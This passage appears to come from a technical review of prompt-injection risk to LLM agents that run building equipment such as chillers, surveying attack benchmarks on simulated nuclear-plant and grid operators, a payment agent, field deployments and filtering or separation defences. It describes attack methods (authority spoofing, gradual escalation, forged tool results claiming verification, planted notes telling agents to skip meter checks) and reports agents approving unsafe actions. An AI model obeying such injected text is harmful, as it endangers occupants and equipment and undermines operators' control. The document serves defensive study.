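The Purdue trials also ended once the model had written its document. A false service interval would not move a valve or change a setpoint, and its harm might appear only months later, when the chiller failed for lack of maintenance. Faster harm would require a second agent that reads the new work order and can write to the BMS. That agent would receive the tenant's remark as an official-looking record from the maintenance system and, if its job is to carry out work orders, as a task.

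An email experiment by Chang and colleagues suggests that such a handover can make a model more likely to carry out a harmful request. The team's optimised emails got a single GPT-4o agent handling the whole job to run a harmful program in 2 to 4 percent of trials, compared with 72 to 80 percent when several GPT-4o agents shared the work. The researchers suspect that the agent running the program trusted the request because it came from another agent and because it never saw the planted email. However, they had also adapted the attack text for the group of agents, which may explain part of the increase.

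## Attack tests on simulated plant and grid operators

*NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker's messages could push a simulated nuclear power station past a safety limit when LLM agents staffed its control room. The plant is a simple model with 14 values, such as pressures and temperatures, so the results are about the agents' decisions, not reactor physics.

### A control room staffed by language models

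Five agents, all using the same model, run the plant. The senior reactor operator has final command. The reactor operator handles the reactor side, the turbine operator handles the steam side, and an auxiliary operator does minor field tasks. A safety adviser reviews the others' decisions.

Ordinary code classifies every action by its type, the equipment it affects and the state of the plant. Minor actions take effect at once, while major ones need approval from a rule-based program that simulates a human supervisor. The code always blocks any action that would bypass a safety system or silence certain alarms.

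The attacker can't give commands directly but can send text through four channels, each with a rough equivalent in a building:

| Attacker in the simulation | Closest building equivalent |
|---|---|
| Outsider who sends notices, enquiries or work requests | Tenant with a help-desk account |
| Someone posing as management or maintenance staff | Contractor who signs a ticket as the chief engineer |
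| Compromised supplier of advisories and draft procedures | Altered manual or service bulletin |
| Compromised AI agent that the operators may consult | Outside energy-saving agent |

An attack session lasts up to ten messages. After each one, the attacker learns whether a safeguard blocked it, which agents reacted and how their replies began. The attacker also sees how many alarms are active and whether any safety function was disturbed. Lee and colleagues call this black-box access because the attacker never sees the agents' prompts or the full state of the plant. In the tests, the attacker was another LLM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote each message after reading the latest feedback.

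The plant has six critical safety functions: controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat from the core, passing that heat out of the plant, keeping the coolant system intact, keeping the containment building intact, and controlling radioactivity. The simulator continually rates each one as intact, degraded or lost. An attack succeeds only if at least one function is lost. Code determines this without an LLM judge. Under a similar rule, 12 °C water in a test on the chiller plant would count as a successful attack only if it led to something like a server room losing its cooling.

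### How often the attacks succeeded

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small models that newer ones have since replaced. They used eight set-ups, which combined normal operation or a small coolant leak, ten optional safeguards all off or all on, and the safety adviser absent or present. Each model had 574 valid sessions:

| Type of attack | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
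|---|---|---|
| All attacks | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Authority spoofing | 37.8% | 54.2% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 50.3% |
| False urgency | 18.9% | 34.5% |
| Extraction of system prompts | 9.0% | 10.6% |

Authority spoofing, in which the attacker poses as a manager, regulator or supplier, was the most successful attack type on both models. Escalation within a single session, one goal in the gradual escalation family, succeeded 43.8 and 56.2 percent of the time. The paper says the family as a whole succeeded more than 40 percent of the time on both models, but its rate on GPT-5.4 mini was lower.

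Every rate in the table is the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function, whatever the attacker was trying to do. An agent that revealed its entire system prompt without harming the plant would therefore count as having resisted the attack. Lee and colleagues take the rates below 11 percent in the last row as a sign that the agents' prompts were well protected, but those rates don't measure how often prompts leaked.

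The same problem affects the results for alarms. Attempts to mask alarms on the pressuriser, the vessel that controls coolant pressure, succeeded in 7.8 percent of sessions on GPT-5.4 mini and 14.1 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues attribute these low rates to a lock in code that stops anyone from silencing forbidden alarms. This explanation fits poorly because the lock was on in only half of the set-ups, and none of the forbidden alarms that the paper names is a pressuriser alarm. When the attacker targeted forbidden alarms, the plant lost a safety function in 17.2 and 42.2 percent of sessions respectively. Since the simulator never lets anyone silence those alarms, the damage must have had another cause.

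Some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the attacker. Half of the set-ups began with a coolant leak, which agents could mishandle without any hostile message, and the paper gives no failure rate for runs without an attack.

Turning on all the optional safeguards lowered the average attack success rate from 27.1 to 20.2 percent on GPT-5.4 mini but left it about the same on Claude Haiku 4.5 (36.4 percent without them, 38.5 percent with them). In normal operation with the safeguards on, adding the safety adviser cut successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 15 sessions in 72 to one, but successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 24 to 31. A difference of seven sessions could easily be chance, so this is better evidence that the adviser failed to help Claude than that it did harm. In the logs, the Claude-based adviser approved many false-authority requests that the GPT-based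 one rejected.

These rates can't be applied directly to the chiller agent. Making a plant lose a safety function is much harder than getting an agent to change one setpoint, which suggests that a building would be easier to attack. But few attackers of a building would get such detailed feedback.

### The same attacks on four models

The attacker wrote new messages for each model, so the gap between the two models partly reflects the attacker's luck. To compare the models more fairly, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded sessions word for word on both models and on two open-weight ones, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 35B. The attack success rates were much closer, at 8.7 percent on Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4 percent on GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen, and 12.1 percent on Gemma. This time Claude did slightly better than GPT, with four fewer successful attacks. Pressuriser alarm masking, which had seemed a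 weak attack before, succeeded in 7 of 18 sessions on Gemma.

Recorded messages probably did worse because they could not be adapted to the agents' replies. The choice of recordings may also have lowered the success rates. Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three attacker messages. Because a session ends once a safety function is lost, this removed every attack that had succeeded in one or two messages, and almost all successful attacks in the original tests needed no more than three.

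No recorded session defeated all four models, while 50 defeated at least one. The paper concludes that the models have almost entirely different weaknesses and suggests that a mixed panel of models could protect a plant. But chance alone would produce much the same pattern. If each model failed at its measured rate, independently of the others, the expected number of sessions defeating at least one would be

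149 × [1 − (1 − 0.114)(1 − 0.087)(1 − 0.121)(1 − 0.114)] ≈ 55

and there would almost certainly be none that defeated all four. Each model went through each session only once, so the test can't distinguish a lasting weakness from an unlucky run. A building owner whose agent fell for an attack therefore can't conclude from these results that a different model would have resisted it.

### One planted record or a conversation

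A planted record can't change in response to the agent, so a tenant who writes a note in a ticket has to guess in advance what the agent will doubt and which values the action gate will accept. In a conversation, the attacker can answer each objection and split a suspicious request into harmless-looking parts.

Earlier messages also stay in the model's input, so if the chiller agent accepts in its second reply that a repair is under way, it will read that statement again before writing its fifth. This can also hurt the attacker, as it did in Irarrázaval's email challenge when early attempts were obvious. A conversation takes more of the attacker's time and leaves a longer trail than a planted record, which can sit in the system for months.

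*NRT-Bench* doesn't show whether earlier messages in a conversation make later ones more likely to work, or whether a conversation just gives the attacker more tries. Its software accepts single-message attacks, but the paper gives no success rate for them. Repetition alone could explain the 37.5 percent success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5, since three independent messages with about a 15 percent chance of success each would produce the same total.

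Other studies give mixed evidence on longer conversations. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that models gave more forbidden answers in longer conversations, but it measured harmful text, not actions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks, because the studies use different turn limits, judges and stopping rules.

A test on a payment agent comes closer to isolating the effect of conversation. People in a public contest wrote 4,371 attacks on an agent in a simulated bank. Uchibeke (*APort Vault*, 2026) replayed them on 14 models, once with only the attacker's last message and once with the full series. Three of the bank's settings allowed payments to some recipients and forbade payments to others. In these settings, with no check outside the model, money went to a forbidden recipient in 10 of 39,324 runs with the last message alone and in 130 of 37,518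 runs with the full series.

Nearly all of the increase came from attacks that forged a tool result to make it look as if the system had already verified the recipient. These made up 111 of the 130 cases. Without them, the counts were 9 for the last message alone and 19 for the full conversation. Even this gap may overstate how much the earlier messages help, because the last message was never meant to work alone.

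The same trick in a building might be a ticket comment that imitates the record of a completed safety check. It might not need a conversation, since veganmosfet fitted a whole forged exchange into one web page.

### Building channels that answer back

Occupant chat is the clearest multi-turn channel in a building, because the attacker sees a reply to every message. *A Zero-Shot Multi-Agent Framework for Human-Building Interaction via Programmatic Reasoning* (Wang, Shen and Mehmani, 2026) describes a chat system for tenants, engineers and managers, tested with data from more than 200 commercial buildings. One agent, the "Doorman", splits each question into tasks, and other agents fetch data or write and run short programs. The system answers questions and doesn't change setpoints. Its design assumes that users ask only about information they are allowed to see, so confidential data would be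 a more obvious target than equipment such as the chiller.

Chat systems that adjust comfort are less developed. Neubauer and colleagues found seven studies that focused mainly on comfort and occupants, and none included a pilot. The system in one study passed occupants' comfort requests to control models but was not connected to live sensors.

A contractor can hold a slower conversation through tickets by adding a comment, reading the help desk's answer and commenting again. The attack is multi-turn only if the agent reads the whole thread and the contractor learns how it reacted. In Zhou and Patel's system, the agent works through a prepared set of questions and produces its findings for facility managers and engineers, so a contractor would have to hear the outcome from one of them. Attackers who use point descriptions, alarm texts or manuals normally get no reply, so they are usually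 limited to a planted record.

### Grid tests from 2024 to 2026

The first tests on energy systems used simpler tasks. When Li and colleagues published their smart-grid study in 2024, they knew of only one earlier study on the risks of LLMs in power systems, which tested no attacks. The revised version of their study covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3.

Li and colleagues also tried a text that told the models to reverse their answers. The models followed this instruction, which required them to work out the right answer first, less reliably than the texts that dictated whether to report an incident. If GPT-4 had always obeyed, its accuracy would have fallen from 93.8 to 6.2 percent. It fell only to 43.4 percent, because GPT-4 answered "yes" to nearly every message.

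Li and colleagues also tested an assistant that held electricity meter data and had instructions to give out only summaries. All five models refused a plain request for the data in each of 100 tests. When the request presented the leak as a formatting task, all five revealed the data every time. *NRT-Bench* counted plant failures rather than leaks, so its low rates for prompt extraction don't show that newer models resist this attack.

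Neither of these early applications could operate equipment. Later work covered agents that propose actions on the grid, though not all of it measured how they respond to injection. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives the example of a tampered work order that instructs an agent to open a heavily loaded power line to clear a fault code. In Rafy's test of an action gate, 84.2 percent of the proposals made under attack were unsafe. These proposals came from a program that picked unsafe actions at random, at a rate Rafy had set to 84 percent. No LLM took part, so the figure is not an ASR. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announces Stormbreaker, a testbed where researchers can change one part of an agent at a time or make a task harder until the agent fails. The announcement gives no attack results.

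*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) measured the effect of a planted note on LLM agents in a test from November 2026. The agents decided whether solar plants could feed more power into a simulated local grid. An attacker falsified the plants' data so that unsafe requests looked safe, but the agents could also read electricity meters that the attacker couldn't alter. Without a note, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 caused no voltage violations in 174 unsafe requests, and in most cases they had checked the meters.

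Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar plants, saying that verification was not required. Haiku approved 2 of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters in the wrong places, and Opus approved none. An action gate with its own access to the meters would have blocked all three approvals. With so few requests, Haiku's true approval rate could be as high as 22 percent and Opus's as high as 12 percent, by the Wilson formula.

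The note gave the agents a reason to skip the check that would have exposed the false data, but it contained no request for anything unsafe. An attacker who had tampered with the chilled-water sensor could try the same thing by writing in a ticket that the second thermometer is faulty and its readings should be ignored.

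## Field evidence on deployments and attacks

Researchers set up the LLM operators in *NRT-Bench* and in Xia's grid test so that they could affect their plants. In a real building, injected text can affect equipment only if the owner has given an LLM some way to control it. Published research describes very few such buildings, although some commercial products offer this capability.

### What researchers have tried in buildings

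Neubauer and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies of LLMs in HVAC published from January 2023 to March 2026. Of the 66 they kept, one dates from 2023, 10 from 2024, 45 from 2025 and 10 from the first quarter of 2026. Almost half (32) are about building energy models, which engineers use for design and retrofit decisions. Only 15 are about control, and 12 of those were done only in simulation. One paper on a hospital's chillers is presented as a field study, but its methods section describes a simulation calibrated to the plant.

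Four of the 66 papers reached what the review calls pilot level, meaning short-term use in a real building with measured results. Two of them describe the same office trial, so there were three deployments. No paper reports sustained operation, so the review rates none as ready now. It rates three as near-term, meaning they have shown the idea can work but need more field testing, integration or clearer governance, and the other 63 as research only.

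Two of the three near-term papers cover the office trial, and the third describes a system that turns the documents of 13 buildings into structured data. Members of the review team disclose that they co-wrote the third paper. A single reviewer assigned all the ratings, and nobody checked them independently.

The review also deliberately excluded preprints and vendors' products, and Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that it may therefore miss the most advanced systems and failed deployments. It is a better guide to what academics had tested by March 2026 than to what building owners have bought.

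The review by Neubauer and colleagues lists six recurring failure modes: unstable reasoning, hidden errors in generated code, energy models that run but are wrong, convincing but false explanations, slow responses, and dependence on commercial models that can change without notice. None of these is an attack, but the list includes only problems that recur in the studies, so an attack could appear on it only if several studies had tested one.

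### The office trial

The strongest field evidence comes from *Office in the Loop*, by researchers at Mitsubishi Electric (an air-conditioning manufacturer) and two other institutions. In early 2024 they used GPT-4 to choose settings for seven HVAC units in a 322 m² office in Yokohama. Thirty workers took part, with about 19 present on an average day. Every two hours the model received temperatures, weather, estimated power use, the workers' comfort ratings and its earlier choices.

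On days when GPT-4 worked without images, the office used 47.9 percent less electricity than under its usual automatic control, which had a fixed setpoint of 23 °C, and a measure of discomfort fell by 26.4 percent. When a second model also described a map of the office, the saving was 35.0 percent. The 47.9 percent figure comes from 13 days in winter. A fixed setpoint is easy to improve on, and some of the saving probably came from switching off units that nobody needed. The effect was still large in a regression that controlled for outdoor temperature and the number of people present.

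People entered GPT-4's settings into the equipment by hand, and human operators double-checked them. GPT-4 therefore acted as a supervisor rather than an agent, so the trial doesn't show what happens when an LLM can write to the equipment directly.

It also had almost nowhere for an attacker to plant text. Workers rated their comfort on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), so they could have submitted false ratings to get more heat, but they could not have submitted instructions.

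The researchers ran the model ten times for each decision and used the most common answer. This could protect against an injection that usually fails but would strengthen one that usually works. If planted text had a 20 percent chance of swaying each run, and the runs were independent, it would sway at least six of the ten only 0.6 percent of the time. With an 80 percent chance, it would do so 97 percent of the time. The permitted range of 18 to 26 °C was part of the prompt, so only the human operators could stop an out-of-range answer from reaching the thermostat.

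The document system, by contrast, reads a great deal of text that other people wrote but has no control over equipment. An agent like the hypothetical one in the chiller plant would combine that exposure to other people's text with the other near-term system's influence over setpoints.

### What commercial assistants can change

Vendors' product descriptions are marketing, but they give some idea of what each assistant can do. Some assistants can only read data. Tridium's *AI Advisor* describes a chat window for Niagara, a building-control software platform, in which an LLM selects the points, alarms and histories it needs to answer a question. None of the LLM's tools can command a point or write a setpoint.

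Injected alarm text could still mislead the people who rely on it. The product also runs scheduled checks and posts the results to a dashboard as red, amber or green cards, so an attacker might try to turn a red card green. The assistant can write one file, a site profile that it builds during set-up. If the model rereads that profile later, text planted in a point description at set-up could stay in its input for a long time.

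Siemens's assistant, Ask Building X, began with an even narrower role. In the Siemens presentation *Don't be left behind*, Smith (2025) shows it with an agent for the user guide. Agents for fault analysis, documentation and data visualisation were still planned.

OBI, an assistant that Johnson Controls (2026) added to its OpenBlue platform, can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The company says it "executes approved workflows" while keeping people involved. DBTA's *Johnson Controls Debuts AI-Powered OpenBlue Platform to Turn Facilities into Intelligent Buildings* gives placing work orders and prioritising maintenance as examples. "Approved" could mean that someone confirms each action or once approved a whole type of workflow. Approving a whole type would resemble the engineer's blanket approval in the WinCC test. Even without access to setpoints, such an assistant could turn an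 injected request into an official work order.

BrainBox AI says users can assign its LLM assistant, ARIA, simple tasks "like adjusting your HVAC schedules and setpoints". ARIA runs on LLMs hosted by Amazon and, the company says, has access to the most recent data on the internet, so it appears to combine write access with text from outside the building. BrainBox AI does not say which sources ARIA reads or whether a person confirms each change. Noda's *Does Agentic AI Work With Your Existing BMS?* describes an agent that reads trends and alarms and writes corrections back to the building management system (BMS) within limits the owner has approved. Noda says the agent can fix problems without waiting for a person to act.

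Automatic control by AI does not always involve a language model, and prompt injection can't reach a controller that takes in only numbers. Siemens' *Comfort AI* (2026) describes a product that sends new setpoints to a building every 15 minutes without human interaction. It calculates them numerically from a thermal model of each zone, which doesn't require a language model. Johnson Controls' *How Can OpenBlue AI Transform Building Performance and Sustainability?* likewise lists autonomous setpoint commands for central plants separately from the platform's recommendations.

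That separation may not last. Memoori, a market research firm, reports that a partnership announced in January 2026 added software for autonomous action to Siemens's Building X platform, starting with a model of the company's headquarters. In *Niagara 5, Cloud Evolution, and the Shift Toward Intelligent Buildings* (2026), Tridium's product chief, Stephen Holicky, says MCP lets language models interact with Niagara "in a trusted way". If an LLM can call a numerical controller as a tool, text that reaches the LLM can affect the controller.

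These products show that the academic review understates what owners can buy. The number of buildings at risk depends most on how many owners have switched on write access, which the products don't show.

### Injected text on the public web

Attacks on LLMs that don't run buildings are easier to count. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive collected in October 2025. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches because many came from tutorials or news articles about the subject. They confirmed 12,075 injections in the archive, on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) across 285 hosts (individual site addresses).

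The researchers also identified who had planted each text:

| Who planted it | Injections | Pages | Hosts | Closest building equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 | Building owner |
| A contributor of content such as job adverts | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 | Contractor who supplies documents |
| A user posting a comment | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 | Tenant with a help-desk account |

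Most of these texts were therefore not attacks by outsiders. Website operators often wanted to keep AI programs from copying their content. Of the 15,387 injections in the archive and two further sources, about 4,000 were meant to protect data, 3,000 to identify AI bots and 1,500 to manipulate a reputation. The most common template was only a request for random numbers. Building owners have no such reason to obstruct an agent they installed themselves, so the proportions would be very different in a BMS.

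Khodayari and colleagues searched for familiar injection phrases, which partly explains why 99 percent of the injections they found tried to override the model's task directly. The search would have missed false facts, such as a wrong service interval or an invented reason for warmer water. The web must therefore contain more planted texts than the search found, and the missed ones may be more effective, since false facts worked best in the Purdue tests on maintenance paperwork.

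The planted instructions that the search found rarely worked. In 5,200 trials, 13 models followed them at most 8 percent of the time when given a page as plain text, with the higher rates coming from smaller models. When the input kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent, perhaps because the structure showed that the instruction came from a hidden comment or header. Software that strips a work order down to plain text before an agent reads it could remove similar clues.

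### Why few incidents are on record

In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, again put prompt injection first in its list of risks for LLM applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by number of incidents alone. The ranking also reflects the views of security practitioners, so it partly measures professional concern.

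OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be true of companies with experienced security staff, but it is less convincing for buildings, where a facilities manager is often in charge of the BMS. The same list moved "excessive agency", the risk that an LLM has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs, from sixth place to third. An example is a chiller agent that can write to every point in the plant when it needs only one.

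Neither the web study nor the OWASP list measures attacks on buildings. Researchers carried out the Gemini attack on a flat's boiler as a demonstration, so it does not count as an incident.

A short record of incidents would be expected even if attacks on buildings often succeeded. The number that become public each year is roughly

buildings exposed × share attacked × share of attacks that succeed × share recognised × share reported

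Suppose 1,000 buildings had LLM agents with write access, 1 percent of them were attacked each year, and 40 percent of those attacks succeeded. If owners recognised one in ten successful attacks and reported one in five of the attacks they recognised, the public record would gain 0.08 incidents a year, or about one every 12 years. These numbers are invented, but they show how little we could infer about the attack success rate from an empty record.

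Few deployments also mean little data for estimating the risk. If 100 buildings had each run such an agent for a year without a successful attack, the true yearly rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent by the Wilson formula. This assumes that every successful attack would become known. If only one in 50 did, as in the invented example, a year without reports would set no useful limit on the rate.

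Attacks are hard to recognise because, as in the chiller example, a BMS log records what changed but not the text the model was given. An investigator would need the model's full input, which is one reason Neubauer and colleagues include logs of prompts and retrieved sources in their minimum requirements for deployment. Tridium says its assistant keeps a running total of the tokens it uses, which could reveal an unusually long input but not its contents.

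Occupants' complaints cannot replace such logs. Johnson Controls reports that one customer's facility team received no comfort complaints while the company's AI controlled the air systems, and cites this as evidence that the savings did not affect comfort. An attack that wasted energy while keeping the rooms comfortable would also produce no complaints. If the rooms became too warm, staff would probably first check for a faulty valve or sensor, and resetting the setpoint would end the complaints without anyone opening the ticket.

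Even an owner who found the planted text might have little reason to disclose it publicly. Disclosure could embarrass the owner and the vendor, and an office being too warm for an afternoon may seem too minor to count as a security incident. The few injections that became public would therefore tend to be those that caused obvious damage.

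## Defences that filter or separate text

An owner who lets an LLM write setpoints can try to deal with injected text before the model acts on it. Software can search the text for known attack phrases, have a trained classifier score it, mark it as untrusted, or keep it away from the component that chooses actions. All four methods can miss attacks and interfere with normal work.

### Pattern filters

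A pattern filter compares text with a list of phrases and formats that attackers often use, and rejects anything that matches. It is fast and needs no training data, but someone has to write the list and keep it up to date.

*Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* describes a layered defence for an agent that schedules a washing machine, a dishwasher and a car charger. The software accepts at most 20 requests a minute and 200 a day, each with no more than 150 characters and 30 words. It then checks each request against more than 50 patterns for attempts to override instructions, reveal the system prompt or obtain access keys. Requests that pass go to the model inside tags that mark them as untrusted. The researchers report that these layers stopped synthetic attacks during development, but they give no counts.

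The limits would suit an office building less well. Many genuine work orders are longer than 30 words, while the tenant's remark about 12 °C water would fit. A limit of 200 requests a day would also allow the 150 tries that Kurakin and colleagues used as the maximum in one test. The paper describes the checks only for users' requests, but the agent also reads the titles of calendar events, where Nassi and colleagues hid their instructions for Gemini.

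Dorzhiev measured how well a filter protected the robot that follows labels. The filter's rules look for suspicious words and formats, and immediately reject any label that mentions both zones. Other suspicious labels go to a second LLM, which classifies them as safe or malicious. Labels that trigger no rule go straight to the robot's own model.

The filter stopped every known attack pattern and let through all 20 harmless commands. But the harmless commands were simple orders to drive to one zone, and with only 20 of them, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 16 percent by the Wilson formula. Dorzhiev then ran 19 disguised attack texts 30 times each. In 58 of the 570 attempts (10.2 percent), the text passed the filter and redirected the robot.

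Two of the 19 texts caused all 58 successes, one working in all 30 attempts and the other in 28. An attacker who found either of them would therefore succeed almost every time, even though the overall success rate was about one in ten. Three more texts also got past the filter, but the robot's model didn't follow them, so the filter missed five of the 19 texts. The second LLM didn't check the two successful texts because no rule had flagged them. An earlier test with simplified rules had given a rate of 52.6 percent, so the result depends heavily on the exact rules.

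The rule against naming both zones blocked at least 11 of the 14 texts that the filter stopped. It works because a normal label names only one zone. But an ordinary work order may well name two chillers, for instance when a technician has to switch from one to the other. Pattern filters are therefore better suited to channels where genuine text is short and predictable, such as alarm messages built from a template.

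### Classifiers that score text

A classifier is a model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. It scores each new text, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, evaluated 15 classifiers on the kind of text that agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, to collect outputs that were certain to be harmless, and then added injected text. A third test set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and code. At the classifiers' standard thresholds, false-alarm rates on harmless tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90 percent. To compare detection fairly, Liu then set each threshold so that 1 percent of harmless texts caused an alarm. Five of the classifiers show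 how much the results varied:

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged (standard threshold) | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

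PIGuard was the best of the 15 on BIPIA and among the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than 1,000 full examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks used in the test. Horizon-Labs did best on both sets of agent tasks. Liu found none of the tasks' attack texts in the parts of Horizon-Labs's training data that could be checked, but that data did include documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. A classifier for a building would probably need training examples that look like the building's own tickets, alarm records and point lists, and none of the 15 was tested on such text.

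False alarms add up when an agent reads many records. If a chiller agent reads 40 tickets every morning and a classifier screens them with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, it would raise a false alarm on about one morning in three, assuming the records are independent. In Liu's test, ProtectAI v2 flagged 30 percent of harmless AgentDojo outputs, which would have stopped 69 percent of the tasks.

Most alarms would also be false if attacks were rare. If one ticket in 10,000 contained an attack, and the classifier caught 80 percent of attacks with the same 1 percent false-alarm rate, the operator would see about 125 false alarms for every attack caught and might soon stop reading them. The software could instead drop flagged tickets without notifying anyone, but it might then discard a genuine report of a refrigerant leak.

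### Ordinary instructions in maintenance text

A filter could mistake ordinary maintenance phrases such as "raise the setpoint" and "reset the alarm" for an attack. Nobody appears to have published how often this happens with real maintenance records.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports the closest figure, a false-alarm rate of 5.7 percent for a combination of defences tested on harmless retrieved text. Most of the false alarms came from text with instruction-like language, such as technical documentation that describes system commands. Work orders may contain more such language than documentation does, so their false-alarm rate could be higher.

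Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, trained a small LLM to delete injected instructions and pass on the rest of the text. A preliminary version, which could not see the user's task, reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to zero by deleting every sentence that looked like an instruction, including many harmless ones. In a maintenance system, that version might remove most of a work order.

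The finished filter also reads the user's task and tries to keep any text relevant to it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the highest ASR among four fixed attacks fell from 42.5 to 1.2 percent, while the share of normal tasks completed fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 percent. Relevance is less useful for spotting the tenant's remark, because a claim that a repair needs warmer chilled water is highly relevant to an agent that runs the chillers.

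However, instructions may not be the main cause of false alarms. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming that a password had been updated. It also flagged 24.6 percent of the excerpts Liu took from the introductory pages of software projects, but only 5.6 percent after Liu removed the formatting code. A BMS export full of brackets, codes and field names could therefore set off a classifier even if it contained no instructions.

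*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes NotInject, a collection of harmless texts containing words common in attacks, which researchers can use to test for over-blocking. A building owner could make a similar collection from old tickets. If a filter raised no false alarms on about 380 genuine tickets, its false-alarm rate would probably be below 1 percent, by the Wilson formula.

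### Marking untrusted text

Marking leaves outside text in place and shows the model where it came from. The software puts special characters or tags around each piece and instructs the model to treat everything inside them as data. This lowers the risk but can't remove it, because the model still reads the marked text.

This method requires the software to know the source of each piece of text. A ticket may contain a tenant's complaint, a help-desk comment and a technician's completion note. If the maintenance system combines them in a single field, the software can mark only the whole ticket as untrusted, including the technician's note. Marking is also a poor fit for an agent that carries out work orders, because the agent would have to follow instructions in text it had been told not to obey.

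Two tests of a marking method called spotlighting on the AgentDojo benchmark had very different results. Both used attacks that posed as an important message. When Wang and colleagues put delimiters around tool outputs, the attack success rate fell from 42.2 to 32.1 percent, and the share of normal tasks completed fell from 81.4 to 77.3 percent. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a fall in attack success from 45.1 to 0.3 percent, but the share of normal tasks completed also fell, from 85.0 to 62.5 percent. The two teams may have used different versions of spotlighting, which can mean adding delimiters or encoding the whole text.

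Added markers can also damage the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DefenseComposer* that markers sometimes corrupted file identifiers that an agent needed for its next step. A BMS point name must also be exact, so one extra character could make a write fail.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

A stricter approach uses a model without tools to read the untrusted text, so that the model with tools never reads it. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). According to *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), the model that plans the work in CaMeL receives only structured summaries of the untrusted text that have passed a policy check.

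Wang and colleagues point out that such systems are much less useful for tasks in which the data is supposed to change what the agent does next. The chiller agent has this kind of task, because it reads work orders to find out whether today's plan should differ from yesterday's.

*AGENTSYS* tries to keep the separation while letting the agent adapt. The main agent starts a separate worker agent for each tool call, and the worker reads the result. Ordinary code then checks the worker's answer and passes on only values in an agreed format. The main agent can use those values to choose its next step, but it never sees the original text.

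With the defence, the ASR on AgentDojo was 0.78 percent, and the agent completed 64.4 percent of normal tasks, about the same as the 63.5 percent without it. Separation without the two additional checks gave an ASR of 2.19 percent. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to keeping planted text out of later decisions. When they tested an undefended agent on four-step tasks, attacks that arrived in the first step succeeded 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.9 percent for those that arrived in the third.

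The protection this would give a chiller plant depends on the agreed format. If a worker can return only an equipment code, a fault category and a date, the tenant's remark doesn't reach the main agent. If the format includes a requested temperature, the worker can return 12 °C as a valid number, and the main agent may accept it. A field for a free-text summary could let through almost anything. Someone who knows the building would have to decide which few values the planner needs from each source of text. Zhou and Patel's 137 maintenance codes suggest that this is practical for work orders.

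Ying and colleagues instead keep untrusted text away from the model that reviews the agent's decisions. The agent reads everything, but the reviewer receives only the operator's instructions, the user's request, the proposed tool call and a short structured history. Across their tests with fixed attacks, the ASR was 0.65 percent and the success rate on normal tasks fell by an average of 1.45 percent. The history can include a short summary of each tool's result, and the software would have to keep a tenant's wording out of that summary.

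### Evidence from smart homes

Two 2026 studies of smart homes came closer to building control than AgentDojo's email and banking tasks do, but neither measured how well a working filter stops deliberate attacks.

*PromptShield Home*, a pilot benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tested both single models and groups of models on its 17 recorded clips. In one group, three models separately considered who was being addressed, whether the action was safe and whether the person had authorised it. This group blocked all 14 unwanted actions but also the three needed ones, including the alert for a real fall. In another arrangement, a language model chose between the decisions of a video model and an audio-visual model. This arrangement allowed one of the 14 unwanted actions and one of the three needed ones.

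The study also compared these models with simple detectors that respond to wake words, body positions or text on a screen. The researchers estimated, without running the detectors, that they would act in all 17 clips. The paper's highest accuracy, 94.1 percent, assumes a perfect selector, which nobody has built, that chooses between the detectors and a video model for each clip. Because the detectors always act and the video model almost never does, choosing correctly between them would require already knowing whether each clip calls for action.

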